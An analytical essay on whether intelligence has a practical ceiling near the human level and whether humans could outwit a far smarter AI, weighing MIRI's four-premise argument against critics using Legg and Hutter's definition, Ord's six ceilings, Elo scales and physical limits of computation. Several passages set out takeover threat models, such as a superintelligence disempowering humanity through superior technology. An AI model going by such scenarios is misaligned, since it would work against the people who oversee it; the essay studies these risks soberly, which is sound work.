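# Is there a ceiling on intelligence, and could humans outwit a far smarter system?

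## The two claims and the argument that joins them

Many arguments that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe rest on two claims about intelligence. The headroom claim is that no practical ceiling lies near the human level. A ceiling is a level of intelligence that a given kind of system cannot pass, whatever sets the limit, and headroom is the distance between the best human performance and that ceiling. The contest claim is that a wide enough gap in intelligence decides the outcome of a conflict. The two claims are independent, because there could be ample headroom without any machine becoming intelligent enough to win every conflict with people.

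Writers on AI risk often illustrate the contest claim by comparing people to an animal, such as a turtle. A turtle can push at a fence, struggle in a vet's hands and pull in its head when a lorry passes, but it cannot plan against any of them because it cannot understand what they are or what they are for. On this comparison, people who expect to outwit a vastly smarter machine are in the turtle's position, and would lose to a move they had never considered. Nobody can give an example of such a move, since anyone who described it would have thought of it, and this is one reason the argument relies so heavily on animals.

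### Intelligence, human level and superintelligence

In this argument, intelligence means skill at reaching goals across many kinds of situation. Most researchers cite Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007), which defines intelligence as how well an agent can "achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The two authors arrived at this wording after collecting more than 70 other definitions, and *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) describes it as among the closest things to a consensus definition. It does not require consciousness, likeness to humans or any fixed list of faculties. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt work on smarter-than-human AI, describes general intelligence in *Why AI Safety?* as proficiency at reasoning, planning and doing science. Legg and Hutter would count those as capacities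 that produce intelligence, perhaps alongside others that humans lack. An IQ score is not a suitable measure here because it only places a person relative to other people.

Legg and Hutter also give the definition a mathematical form. An agent (anything that acts) and an environment exchange signals in turns: the agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, a number between 0 and 1. Write V(π, μ) for the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ, and K(μ) for the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ. The agent's universal intelligence is then

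Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every environment that a computer program could describe and whose total reward stays finite. Each extra bit of description halves an environment's weight, so an environment that takes 20 bits to describe counts about a thousandth as much as one that takes 10. Deep Blue, IBM's chess supercomputer, comes out very low on this measure, below a crude learner that merely keeps a table of which actions have paid off, because chess is one environment among a great many and Deep Blue can do nothing in the others. Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, since no program can compute K for every case. Its use is to pin down what "more intelligent" means when the things under comparison are as different as a person and a machine.

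A single number for intelligence can hide uneven abilities, though. Under the nonlinear model in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a system can make silly errors and still have outstanding general intelligence, and an excellent score on one type of task, such as an IQ test, does not justify assuming broad ability. "Human level" therefore means the performance of capable human experts across the full range of mental tasks, unless the text names a single task. No individual person meets that standard, and a machine may far exceed it in one field while falling well short in another.

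A superintelligence is a system that greatly exceeds the best humans in virtually all mental tasks. This definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who described an intellect far better than humans at thinking "in virtually all domains of interest" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In a piece for Edge, he compared it with "the best human brains".

The word "superintelligence" has looser and stricter uses, and some would settle the argument by definition. In their summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill they put forward in September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar include any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. A machine exactly at human level would qualify, so this definition doesn't require any headroom above humans. They also include any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment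 of humanity, which makes the contest claim true by definition. Hector Zenil of King's College London uses the word more strictly. He told Nautilus, in *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026), that a superintelligence would be flawless at abstracting the key features of data and at predicting whatever can be predicted. A system could be far beyond every human and still fall short of that. President Trump has directed his administration to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", as Common Dreams reported in *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, so the term may soon cover even simple AI systems in American government documents.

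People disagree over whether superintelligence already exists partly because they use the word loosely. *What will more intelligence actually do for us?*, on the blog Noahpinion, says that it "is certainly here" and that the world remains much the same. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told CBS News, in *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* (2026), that today's systems are "nowhere near" the general capabilities of humans. By Bostrom's definition, a system that is brilliant at mathematics and code would not qualify unless it were also greatly better than humans at nearly everything else.

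### What the headroom claim does and does not assert

MIRI makes the claim in *The Problem* (2025), its introduction to AI as an extinction threat, which says there "isn't a ceiling at human-level capabilities". Under that heading, it cites the speed of computer hardware, the ease of adding more of it, the record of game-playing programs and the accidents of human evolution. It concludes only that AI is much less likely to get stuck for long at roughly the level of the best human scientists and engineers.

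This is much weaker than the claim that intelligence has no limit, but it is all the argument needs. Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence has a maximum, and an agent Hutter named AIXI attains it. AIXI weighs every environment it might be in by how simple that environment is and how well it fits the history so far, then picks the action with the greatest expected future reward. No computer can run it. So intelligence does have a limit on the best-known formal definition, but we don't know how far below it humans are. Legg and Hutter suspect that people would do well in very simple environments, but they find it hard to judge how people would do in complex ones, because much of the brain is specialised for handling input from human senses.

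A proof from physics or mathematics that intelligence is bounded would therefore refute MIRI only if the bound were close to human level. MIRI also cannot infer from a distant bound that a machine could do anything. Some tasks leave little room to outperform people, either because people already do them almost perfectly (*The Power of Intelligence* gives the example of tic-tac-toe) or because they are so hard that no intelligence could do them well. The headroom claim is compatible with there being many tasks of both kinds.

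The word "practical" also matters. In the online resources for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the leading figures at MIRI, ask whether there is a practical ceiling on how smart something can get. A limit that cost, energy or lack of data imposed on any machine people could build would matter a great deal, even if theory allowed far more intelligence. But a limit that only a planet-sized computer would reach has no practical importance.

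MIRI gives no figure for how close to the ceiling counts as "near", and there is no agreed unit for measuring the distance. The standard has to come from the contest claim. The gap between human intelligence and the ceiling is large enough for the argument if a system at the ceiling would be decisively stronger than we are.

### The argument in four premises

With these definitions the whole argument runs as follows.

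1. No practical ceiling on intelligence lies near the human level.
2. AI development will carry systems well past the human level.
3. In a conflict, a wide enough gap in intelligence decides the outcome.
4. The gap between such systems and humans would be that wide.

Therefore humans could not rely on outwitting such a system.

The argument does not cover whether the system would be hostile to people, or in conflict with them at all. MIRI argues separately that it would be in conflict with them, because indifference to human life would be enough to cause conflict.

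Proponents usually state the argument more briefly. Oxford University Press's summary of Bostrom's book puts it in a single conditional sentence, saying that if machine brains come to surpass human brains "as ours surpass those of other animals", they could become as powerful relative to us as we are to the animals. The if-clause contains premises 1, 2 and 4, and the rest is premise 3. Critics have long tended to spell out the steps. *Superintelligence* (2016), a sceptical talk on the website Idle Words, broke Bostrom's case down premise by premise, starting with the observation that thinking minds exist.

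The conclusion needs all four premises. If someone gives each premise an 80% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are true, the chance that all four are true is about 40%. That figure measures how strongly this argument supports its conclusion, not how likely humans are to win, since they might lose for reasons that have little to do with wits, such as being outnumbered or slower.

**Premise 1** needs evidence about where limits lie and where humans stand relative to them. Superhuman performance on one task shows room for improvement beyond human level only on that task, so the premise needs many such tasks, preferably of the kind that matter in a conflict, such as science, planning and persuasion. Evidence against it would be a task on which the strongest machines level off where the best people do, even though nobody has come close to mastering it.

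**Premise 2** is a forecast. Even if intelligence can exceed the human level, it doesn't follow that anyone will build a system that does. The blogger at Bayesian Investor calls MIRI's line about the ceiling "an important truth", but disagrees with MIRI about how readily human-level AI would become superintelligence. The relevant evidence is the trend in what AI systems can do, and whether that trend changes as they near human performance. Experts are divided. Max Tegmark of MIT told CBS News that "we're getting so close to being outsmarted", while Darrell West of the Brookings Institution expects that AI will take years, if not decades, to match human skills comprehensively. Premise 2 is also the only one of the four that people could choose to make false, which is the aim of the Sanders and Casar bill.

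**Premise 3**, the contest claim, doesn't follow from defining intelligence as skill at reaching goals. Υ is a weighted sum over environments, so an agent can score near the top and still do badly in one complicated environment, such as a struggle with eight billion people. A sensible choice can also turn out badly. Legg and Hutter imagine a questioner who lays twenty $10 notes on a table and asks "Yes or No?" about each in turn. In the first twelve rounds, "Yes" wins the note, and an intelligent player learns to keep saying it. In the thirteenth, the questioner shoots anyone who answers "Yes", so a less intelligent player who hasn't seen the pattern may answer "No" and survive.

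So premise 3 needs evidence from actual contests between unequal sides, including contests with hidden information, luck and lopsided resources. MIRI's case for it rests more on technology than on cunning. MIRI pictures a superintelligence as, at minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists working around the clock at ten thousand times human speed, and expects it to win for the same reason a 21st-century army would beat an 11th-century one. MIRI grants that experiments take time and that such a nation would not necessarily develop technology ten thousand times faster. How much this weakens the argument depends on how far clever planning can replace slow experiments.

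MIRI's definition of superintelligence also partly assumes the conclusion. It requires that a system substantially surpass humans in all capacities, "including economic, scientific, and military ones", and a system that does so has more or less won already. Bostrom's definition covers only cognitive performance, so it still has to be shown that thinking better leads to winning. Brock (2026) questions this step in *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument*. He writes that the comparison with animals (in his essay, Bostrom's gorillas) gives the listener a picture of helplessness but does not establish which capacities would put a machine in that position over us. Establishing that requires an account of what the machine can accomplish and how those accomplishments turn into power over people who may resist. Brock is right that the picture is no substitute for evidence, though this leaves open whether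 the evidence exists.

**Premise 4** is the easiest to overlook because it is built into the turtle comparison. Comparing us to turtles assumes a gap as wide as the one between turtles and people, and premises 1 and 2 don't establish a gap of that size. Both would be true of a system only moderately better than the best humans, and such a system might well lose. MIRI's wording on this point varies. On its website, MIRI writes that programs in board games and protein structure prediction spent little or no time at the level of top professionals before "surpassing human abilities", but the copy it posted to a discussion forum has "vastly surpassing". The website wording supports premise 1. Only the forum wording comes close to supporting premise 4, and only for those tasks.

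The premise needs a way to measure the gap between humans and a future machine on the same scale as the contests that support premise 3. It also needs to specify who is on the human side, which should not be one person alone. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to Bostrom's book, gives the example of a chain store stopping a thief. The store reacts no more slowly than a person whose chewing gum is being taken, because it did its thinking beforehand. It may have spent months or years working out, probably much more cleverly than any individual, how to have someone standing ready. Humanity also meets its opponents with institutions and advance plans. Tegmark likewise compares machines with humanity as a whole when he says that a cluster of AIs smarter than all eight billion people together would certainly count as superintelligence.

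## What a ceiling on intelligence would be

Several things could stop machines from becoming more intelligent, and some would do so long before others. Toby Ord of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative lists six in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper on what might happen if AI systems did more and more of the work of designing their successors. All six are ceilings in the sense used here, but one applies to every possible mind, while others apply only to minds that run on a certain kind of chip or learn in a certain way.

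### Six kinds of ceiling

The highest ceiling is the limit of intelligence itself. Ord points out that even an optimal reasoner would not know everything or be able to do everything. It would have to run experiments to gain knowledge, it could lose a game that was stacked against it, and it might find chaotic systems and other agents impossible to predict. For example, no player, however intelligent, could expect to win more than a third of the rounds of rock-paper-scissors against someone who chose every move by rolling a die.

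The limit of intelligence per unit of resource is below that. Perfect hardware running perfect algorithms would still need matter and energy, and our solar system has only one of the galaxy's roughly 200 billion stars. A mind that drew on the whole galaxy might be more intelligent than one that drew on a single star. But nobody could build it for a very long time, because expansion into space is slow and the volume within reach grows only with the cube of time.

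A ceiling can also come from a hardware paradigm, meaning one way of building computers. The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, and the next section gives figures for the gap. Even if engineers in the 1940s had perfected the vacuum tube, it would not have matched a modern transistor.

Algorithms have the same kind of limit. Ord's example is the neural network, the type of program behind current AI. Even the best one may be much less intelligent than the best program that could run on the same computer. Sorting a list shows how large such a gap can be. To put a million names in alphabetical order, bubble sort, which keeps swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order, can need about 500 billion comparisons. Merge sort, which sorts small groups and then combines them, needs about 20 million. A programmer can't get that speed by refining bubble sort and has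 to change methods.

Training data can run out too. People know much that they never write down, such as how dough feels when it is ready or why an office does things its own way. A system could be very intelligent and still lack the skills that depend on such knowledge. Ord also notes that much recent progress has come from AI systems practising on problems whose answers a computer can check. In fields without a clear way to rate results, performance may level off however much computing power the system has.

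The last item on Ord's list is anything in the starting system that stops progress even earlier. For example, an AI agent might repeatedly redesign its scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and instructions, without changing the model itself. Ord thinks it might find some improvements but doubts it would get very far.

These ceilings can be far apart, and progress stops at the lowest one that nobody finds a way around. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers considers simulating a human brain neuron by neuron, a method that could stop at exactly the human level. Beyond a certain point, improving the simulation makes the copy more faithful to the person but not more intelligent. That ceiling would apply only to copying brains, and engineers might get past it by modifying the copies, or by running them on faster hardware and having them work on a different method.

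Chalmers also considers whether humans are at a local maximum, meaning that more intelligent minds are possible but no easy path leads to them from minds like ours. A walker on top of a foothill is in this position, since every step leads down even if there is a mountain across the valley. He also considers whether the limit on what people can create happens to lie at human-level intelligence. He finds neither idea very plausible, but he does not rule them out.

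Ord warns against assuming that self-improving AI would stop only at the limits of intelligence itself, and then treating the result as omniscient or perfectly rational. The AI could level off well below those limits. The opposite mistake is to see one method level off and conclude that machines in general have reached their ceiling. The headroom claim is about the lowest ceiling that a change of method cannot get past, which is harder to locate than the limits of physics or of current neural networks.

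### Why a steep curve does not locate the ceiling

If AI has a ceiling, we might hope to see it coming in the curve of progress. The usual model of saturation is the logistic equation, which also describes an animal population filling its habitat:

dA/dt = kA − kA²/K

Here A is the level of capability, t is time, k is the growth rate when nothing gets in the way, and K is the ceiling. The term kA alone would give exponential growth. The term kA²/K represents whatever holds growth back, which for animals is overcrowding. The right-hand side can be rewritten as kA(1 − A/K), so the proportional growth rate is close to k when A is far below K, half of k when A is half of K, and zero when A equals K.

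Suppose two AI projects both start at a capability of 1 and would double every year if nothing held them back, which makes k about 0.693. One has a ceiling of 10 and the other has a ceiling of 10,000. The equation gives these values:

| Year | Ceiling of 10 | Ceiling of 10,000 | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.36 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 1 | 1.82 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 2 | 3.08 | 4.00 | 4 |
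| 3 | 4.71 | 7.99 | 8 |
| 5 | 7.80 | 31.9 | 32 |
| 10 | 9.91 | 929 | 1,024 |
| 15 | 10.0 | 7,662 | 32,768 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 9,906 | 1,048,576 |

The two projects differ by 4% after six months and 9% after a year, although one ceiling is a thousand times higher than the other. Ord describes the available measurements of machine intelligence as rough and noisy, so a gap of that size would be easy to miss. An observer also would not know k in advance. If the project with the low ceiling had a k of 0.81, it too would double in its first year, and after two years it would reach 3.6, compared with 4.0 for the other project.

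By year three the difference is clear, but by then the project with the low ceiling is almost halfway to it. The project with the high ceiling doesn't fall 9% behind unlimited growth until year ten, when its capability has risen more than 900-fold. In this model, a ceiling hardly affects the curve until the system is within a factor of about ten of it. People who say that every exponential turns into an S-curve are probably right about AI, but we can't infer from that whether the bend comes at twice the human level or a million times that level.

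A slowdown is also ambiguous, because growth can slow without nearing a ceiling. Ord thinks each round of AI improvement probably has some minimum duration. Rewriting a scaffold takes seconds, but designing a better training process takes months, and replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips could take decades. If AI systems sped up their own development until each round took the minimum time, the growth rate would stop rising. Capability might then keep doubling at regular intervals, with the ceiling perhaps still far off.

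Diminishing returns, where each further unit of effort yields less than the one before, do not always produce a ceiling either. Chalmers gives the example of a 10% gain in intelligence that leads to a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Gains that keep halving add up to a total rise of about 21%, however many generations follow. If the nth gain is instead 10% divided by n (10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5%, and so on), intelligence takes more than 600 generations to double, but it eventually passes any level. This second series has no ceiling, even though its first two gains are the same as in the halving series and its third differs by less than a percentage point.

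### What "twice as smart" could mean

I gave the projects in the table a capability of 1, 10 or 10,000 without naming the units, and nobody has agreed on units for intelligence. Ord separates two difficulties. People disagree about what counts as intelligence, and even if they agreed on how to rank every system from least to most intelligent, they would still have to decide how far apart to place them.

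Chess shows why the spacing matters. Players and programs have an Elo rating, a scale of playing strength on which a difference in points gives the expected score between two players. A win counts as 1, a draw as a half and a loss as 0. If d is the opponent's rating minus the player's own, then

expected score = 1/(1 + 10^(d/400))

Two equal players each have an expected score of 0.5. A player with a 400-point lead has a d of −400 and an expected score of 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 0.91. Leaving draws aside, that player's odds of winning are ten to one, and each further 400 points multiplies the odds by ten.

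Ord explains that Elo is really the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, in which the odds of one player beating another are the ratio of their strengths. Chess programs have improved at a roughly steady rate in Elo points, and some papers therefore report that chess AI is improving only linearly. They could equally report that it is improving exponentially, since the odds of beating a fixed opponent have multiplied at a steady rate. Take a program that starts level with a human champion and gains 100 points a year while the champion's rating stays the same:

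| Year | Lead in Elo points | Odds of winning | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 400 | 10 to 1 | 90.9% |
| 8 | 800 | 100 to 1 | 99.0% |
| 12 | 1,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

(The section on beating stronger opponents covers how well the formula holds across such wide gaps.) The same progress is linear in rating points, exponential in odds, and saturating in expected score. From around year eight, the program was still gaining rating points as fast as ever, but a match against the champion was no longer a useful test, so anyone who saw only the expected score might think the program had stopped improving.

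"Twice as smart" could therefore mean several things, even in chess. It could mean twice the odds of winning, which takes a lead of only about 120 Elo points. The stronger player's expected score would then be 67%, and a spectator might not notice the difference in a short match. It can't mean twice the rating, because the zero of the Elo scale is arbitrary, and adding 1,000 points to everybody's rating would leave every prediction unchanged. Outside chess, it could mean making half as many mistakes, or solving problems that take people twice as long. Each of these possible meanings can be tested, and a system could easily satisfy one without the others.

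This also affects Chalmers's argument. He defines superintelligence as being at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse, which assumes that we can compare the two distances. He concedes that if his argument for an intelligence explosion succeeds on one measure, it will almost certainly fail on a rescaled one, perhaps a logarithmic one. He therefore allows only measures that fit our intuitions about intelligence well enough. That seems reasonable for comparing a mouse with a person, but I doubt anyone has reliable intuitions about how far apart two superhuman machines are.

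Some measures can even go to infinity without anything remarkable happening. Engineers often measure a machine by its mean time between failures. A system that goes from one failure in a hundred tasks to one in a million has improved 10,000-fold by this measure, while its success rate has risen from 99% to 99.9999%. If it never failed, the time between failures would be infinite and the success rate would be 100%. Ord thinks that the time horizon, a well-known measure of AI progress published by the testing organisation METR, is somewhat like this. It tracks how long a task an AI can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person. An infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of computer work in METR's tests. The system might still be uncreative, or need far more examples than a person does to learn something new.

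A machine that nothing can outperform is at the ceiling on every scale that ranks systems in the same order, but how far another system is below the ceiling depends on the scale. A chess program that beats the best human 99% of the time has one percentage point left to gain in expected score, but possibly hundreds of points left to gain in Elo. So two people could agree completely about what machines can do and still disagree about whether the ceiling is "near" the human level. For arguments about conflict between people and machines, the most useful scale would be one like the odds of winning in chess, which measures how much more often the stronger side wins.

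### Whether intelligence is a single quantity

All of this assumes that intelligence can go up and down. Kevin Kelly (2017), the founding editor of *Wired* magazine, denies this in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, on his blog The Technium. He argues that intelligence is a mixture of many kinds of thinking, so "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept. He asks readers to imagine ranking eight animals by intelligence, including an octopus, a parrot, a gorilla and a squirrel. Scientists have no such ranking, and the squirrel can remember where it left several thousand acorns, which no person could do.

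Kelly then asks what evidence there is that humans aren't already at the limit. Everything else in physics is finite, he says, so intelligence probably is too, and "Why can't we be at the maximum?" In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell includes the appeal to finiteness among arguments that "hardly merit refutation". A finite quantity can still be enormous, and the headroom claim doesn't require intelligence to be infinite. Kelly's question about the maximum is fairer, but he partly answers it in his own essay. He writes that calculators and search engines already exceed us in certain dimensions, so humans can't be at the maximum in those. And if human thinking is only one of a million possible kinds, as he suggests, it would be a strange coincidence for it to be the best at everything.

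Kelly also said in 2017 that AI was not getting twice as smart every three years, or even every ten. He quoted the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who had told him that AI improves by levels and that each additional level takes an exponential increase in computation and complexity. Kelly concluded that only the effort was growing exponentially. Ord's chess example makes this hard to assess, because steady progress in levels may be exponential on some other scale. Kelly also reports that the experts he asked had no metric for intelligence.

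*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, whose nonlinear model the previous section mentioned, makes a more careful philosophical case against a single scale. To give a system an overall score, someone would have to list every type of mental task, decide how much each one counts, test the system on all of them and combine the results. One scheme might give a score of 3.56, and another, about equally plausible, might give a very different one. The paper adds that humans are an odd choice of standard, since we find it easy to learn a language and hard to reason about abstract propositions, and a different species might well find the opposite.

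Whether a person or a machine counts as more intelligent can depend on how their skills are weighted. Suppose a person scores 70 in mathematics and 80 in dealing with people, while a machine scores 95 and 40. If both skills count equally, the person averages 75 and the machine 67.5. If mathematics counts for four-fifths of the total, the person gets 72 and the machine 84. The facts don't settle which weights to use. Legg and Hutter's measure gives the greatest weight to the simplest environments, but other weightings could be defended.

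But suppose the machine improves until it scores 95 in mathematics and 85 in dealing with people. It now beats the person however we weight the two scores. Princeton CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a blog post replying to Kelly, makes the same point with baseball. Playing centre field takes running, throwing, judging pitches and hitting, and no single number captures all of them. Still, every major-league centre fielder is vastly better at it than the post's author, because they are better at every component. So "smarter than humans" has a clear meaning in at least one case, where a machine is ahead of people on every dimension.

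Russell argues that a machine could be dangerous without surpassing humans on every dimension. Chimpanzees probably have better short-term memories than we do, even for strings of digits. By Kelly's reasoning, that makes it meaningless to call humans smarter than chimpanzees, but chimpanzees survive only because we let them. Their better memory hasn't helped them because it doesn't decide conflicts between chimpanzees and people. A machine could likewise be worse than people at many things and still be better at everything that matters in a contest.

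A commenter on the Princeton post questioned the baseball example, asking whether we understand intelligence as well as we understand the skills a centre fielder needs, which we can measure objectively. I think this is the best objection to the reply, and it also applies to Russell's chimpanzees. We know which human abilities mattered against chimpanzees because that contest is over. For a conflict with machines, we would have to identify the relevant abilities beforehand, and we might miss one.

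Kelly also argues that engineers can never optimise everything at once. A mind that does everything will be worse at each task than a mind built for that task alone, and no single machine beats the average person at every physical activity. Such trade-offs are real, but they apply most strictly when resources are fixed. A phone does far more than a pocket calculator from the 1970s, and it is also faster at arithmetic. The argument also rules out only a single machine that is the best at everything. It doesn't rule out a machine that beats humans, who are not the best possible design for most tasks either, or a group of specialised machines working together. Kelly accepts that machines as a class already outdo any individual person physically.

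*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* nevertheless gives a reason to doubt that any machine will pass us in virtually every mental task. As long as its architecture differs from ours, people will probably keep some strengths that it lacks. Some image-recognition programs, for example, perform well overall but misidentify a picture after changes too slight for a human to see. The paper treats such errors as blind spots, comparable to our own optical illusions. If machines always keep a few blind spots, superintelligence in Bostrom's sense may never arrive, even if a system greatly exceeds us at almost everything that affects a conflict.

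The headroom claim does not need a single scale of intelligence. In a section of his paper called "The Intelligence Explosion Without Intelligence", Chalmers replaces intelligence with two specific capacities. The first, such as programming ability, has to be useful for building systems that have more of it. The second is something we care about for its own sake, such as the ability to do science or make weapons, and it has to rise along with the first. Whether the two rise together is a question of fact, and the answer may vary from case to case. The ability to do science seems more likely to rise with the first capacity than the capacity to be happy does.

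Similarly, premise 1 becomes a list of separate claims that machines can go well beyond the best humans at research, strategy, persuasion, deception, writing software, and whatever else decides a conflict. This version avoids Kelly's objection, but it is harder to establish, because a low ceiling on just one of these abilities could give people something to exploit.

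## Limits set by physics, computation and mathematics

A machine has to compute to use any of its abilities, and computing takes energy, matter and time. Physicists have worked out the minimum of each, so physics puts a ceiling on machine intelligence, though a very distant one. Mathematics adds different limits, which apply to people as much as to machines.

### The energy cost of erasing a bit

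In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, found the least heat a computer can give off when it erases a bit, which means resetting it to 0 without keeping any record of its earlier value. Before the reset the bit has two possible states, and afterwards it has one. The entropy of a system with W equally likely states is k ln W, where k is Boltzmann's constant, so the reset lowers the bit's entropy from k ln 2 to zero. Total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings have to gain at least k ln 2. Heat Q flowing into surroundings at temperature T raises their entropy by Q/T, which gives

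Q ≥ kT ln 2

Landauer's principle sets the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. At body temperature, about 310 kelvin, that minimum is 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 310 × 0.693, or about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on what might follow human-level AI, lists the principle among the limits that would bind any superintelligence.

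The brain uses about 20 watts. If all of that power went to erasing bits at the minimum energy set by Landauer's limit, the brain could erase about 6.7 × 10²¹ bits a second. Most estimates of the computation it actually performs are much lower. In a 2020 report for the funder Open Philanthropy, Joe Carlsmith judged that 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations a second would more likely than not be enough to match the brain's performance, and gave less than a 10% chance that it would take more than 10²¹. The Landauer figure is almost seven million times his first number and about seven times his second.

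Bit erasures and arithmetic operations are different units, so neither ratio measures how far the brain is from the physical limit. Multiplying two numbers on an ordinary chip takes hundreds or thousands of logic gates, and most gates lose information (an AND gate turns two bits into one). If each operation erased 1,000 bits, the brain's 20 watts would be enough for 6.7 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, which is 6,700 times 10¹⁵. But a computer can in principle avoid erasing bits by keeping enough intermediate results to run its calculation backwards, and Landauer's principle sets no minimum energy for such a machine.

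Present chips use far more energy than the Landauer limit requires. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip released in 2022, performs roughly 10¹⁵ sixteen-bit operations a second on 700 watts, so each operation uses about 240 million times the minimum energy for erasing one bit. Anson Ho and two co-authors estimated in 2023 that silicon chips of the usual design could become about 200 times more efficient than that year's chips. Even then, a simple four-bit operation would use about 70,000 times the minimum for one erasure, far more than it needs.

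A machine also isn't limited to the 20 watts a brain uses. A one-gigawatt data centre draws as much power as 50 million brains, so engineers can supply a machine with far more power than a brain uses long before they match the brain's efficiency.

### Mass, memory and the speed of light

Other limits depend on the amount of matter in the computer. Hans Bremermann argued in 1962 that a mass m cannot process more than mc²/h bits a second, where c is the speed of light and h is Planck's constant, which gives 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits a second for one kilogram. Seth Lloyd of MIT reached a similar figure in 2000, using a theorem of quantum mechanics that a system with energy E needs at least h/4E seconds to change into a clearly different state. If all the mc² energy of a kilogram of matter went into computing, it could make 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ such changes a second. This is more than 10³⁵ times Carlsmith's central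 estimate for the brain, although the units again differ.

Nobody will build Lloyd's computer, because its matter would have to turn into radiation at hundreds of millions of degrees and be held inside a one-litre box. But a machine a trillion trillion times slower than Lloyd's limit could still carry out 500 billion times as many steps a second as Carlsmith's estimate. The physical limit on memory is also far above what the brain is likely to store. The physicist Jacob Bekenstein showed that a region of given size and energy can hold only so much information, and for an object with the mass and size of a brain the maximum is about 2 × 10⁴² bits. The brain has well over a hundred trillion synapses, the connections between its nerve cells. At a generous 100 bits each, they would store a little over 10¹⁶ bits.

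In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, Yampolskiy (2015) infers from such results that the matter available in the universe sets a definite upper limit on intelligence. He adds that we are obviously far from this limit.

The speed of light restricts large machines much sooner. The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at roughly 100 metres a second, so a signal takes about 1.5 milliseconds to cross a brain 15 centimetres long. Light travels 450 kilometres in that time, so a machine 450 kilometres across could be as closely connected as a brain if it ran at the brain's speed. If it ran a million times faster, it would have to fit within 45 centimetres to stay as closely connected. A signal from one side of the Earth to the other takes at least 67 milliseconds by the surface route. In that time, a mind running a million times faster than ours could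 do the equivalent of 18 hours' thinking.

One mind cannot be extremely large, extremely fast and tightly connected at once, because signals take time to cross it. In the essay *Universal Limits on Intelligence*, Raye notes that this delay gets worse as the computer grows. A planet-sized system would have to work more like a company whose offices write to each other than like a single brain. This limit doesn't protect humans, who also have to coordinate by sending messages and send them far more slowly. Genewein and colleagues count a collective of millions of AI copies as a single superintelligence, and consider a plateau near human intelligence especially unlikely for collectives.

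### Questions that no program can answer in general

Some limits would remain even for a computer with unlimited time and memory. The classic example is the halting problem. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run for ever. Suppose a program H could. A programmer could then write a program D that runs H on D itself, then loops for ever if H predicts that D will stop, and stops if H predicts that D will run for ever. H is wrong about D either way, so H cannot exist. Kurt Gödel had proved a related result in 1931, that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic, and simple enough for a computer to list, leaves some true statements about numbers unproved.

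Turing's proof rules out a single method that works for all programs. It doesn't stop anyone from settling the question for a particular program, and engineers routinely prove that software for aircraft or railways will behave as intended. Rice's theorem extends the result from halting to every non-trivial question about what a program computes. Raye goes too far in concluding from this that a superintelligence could reason about another superintelligence, or about itself, only by simulating it. A chess player can confidently predict that a top chess program will beat them in their next game, without running the program or knowing any of its moves. The theorem also rules out only methods that work for arbitrary programs, and a machine could build others in a form that is easy to check.

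Yampolskiy does report one argument of this type that would put a limit near the human level. The computer scientist Jiří Wiedermann places cognitive systems on an infinite ladder, based on one that mathematicians use to rank problems no computer can solve, and puts human-level intelligence no higher than a low rung. Yampolskiy thinks a machine that reached human level would be unlikely to climb further, because the higher rungs require information that no computation can produce. But a rung only describes which questions a system could answer given unlimited time. A programmable calculator with unlimited extra memory would be on the same rung as the largest data centre, so a machine could share our rung and still be far better than us at science or war.

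### Problems whose cost explodes

Many solvable problems require too much computation once they are large. The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities. Twenty cities allow about 6 × 10¹⁶ trips, and sixty allow about 7 × 10⁷⁹, which is close to the number of atoms in the observable universe. Some methods avoid checking every trip, but for every known method that guarantees the shortest one, the worst-case running time grows exponentially with the number of cities.

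Faster hardware helps very little with such problems. Suppose a computer can just manage a problem of size 50, and its owner makes it a million times more powerful:

| Cost of a problem of size n | Largest size before | Largest size after |
|---|---|---|
| n | 50 | 50 million |
| n² | 50 | 50,000 |
| n³ | 50 | 5,000 |
| 2ⁿ | 50 | 70 |

Even going from 10¹⁵ operations a second to Lloyd's limit for a kilogram would only raise the last entry from 50 to about 169. Most of the extra computing power that physics allows beyond the brain's would therefore help little with finding exact answers to problems of this type.

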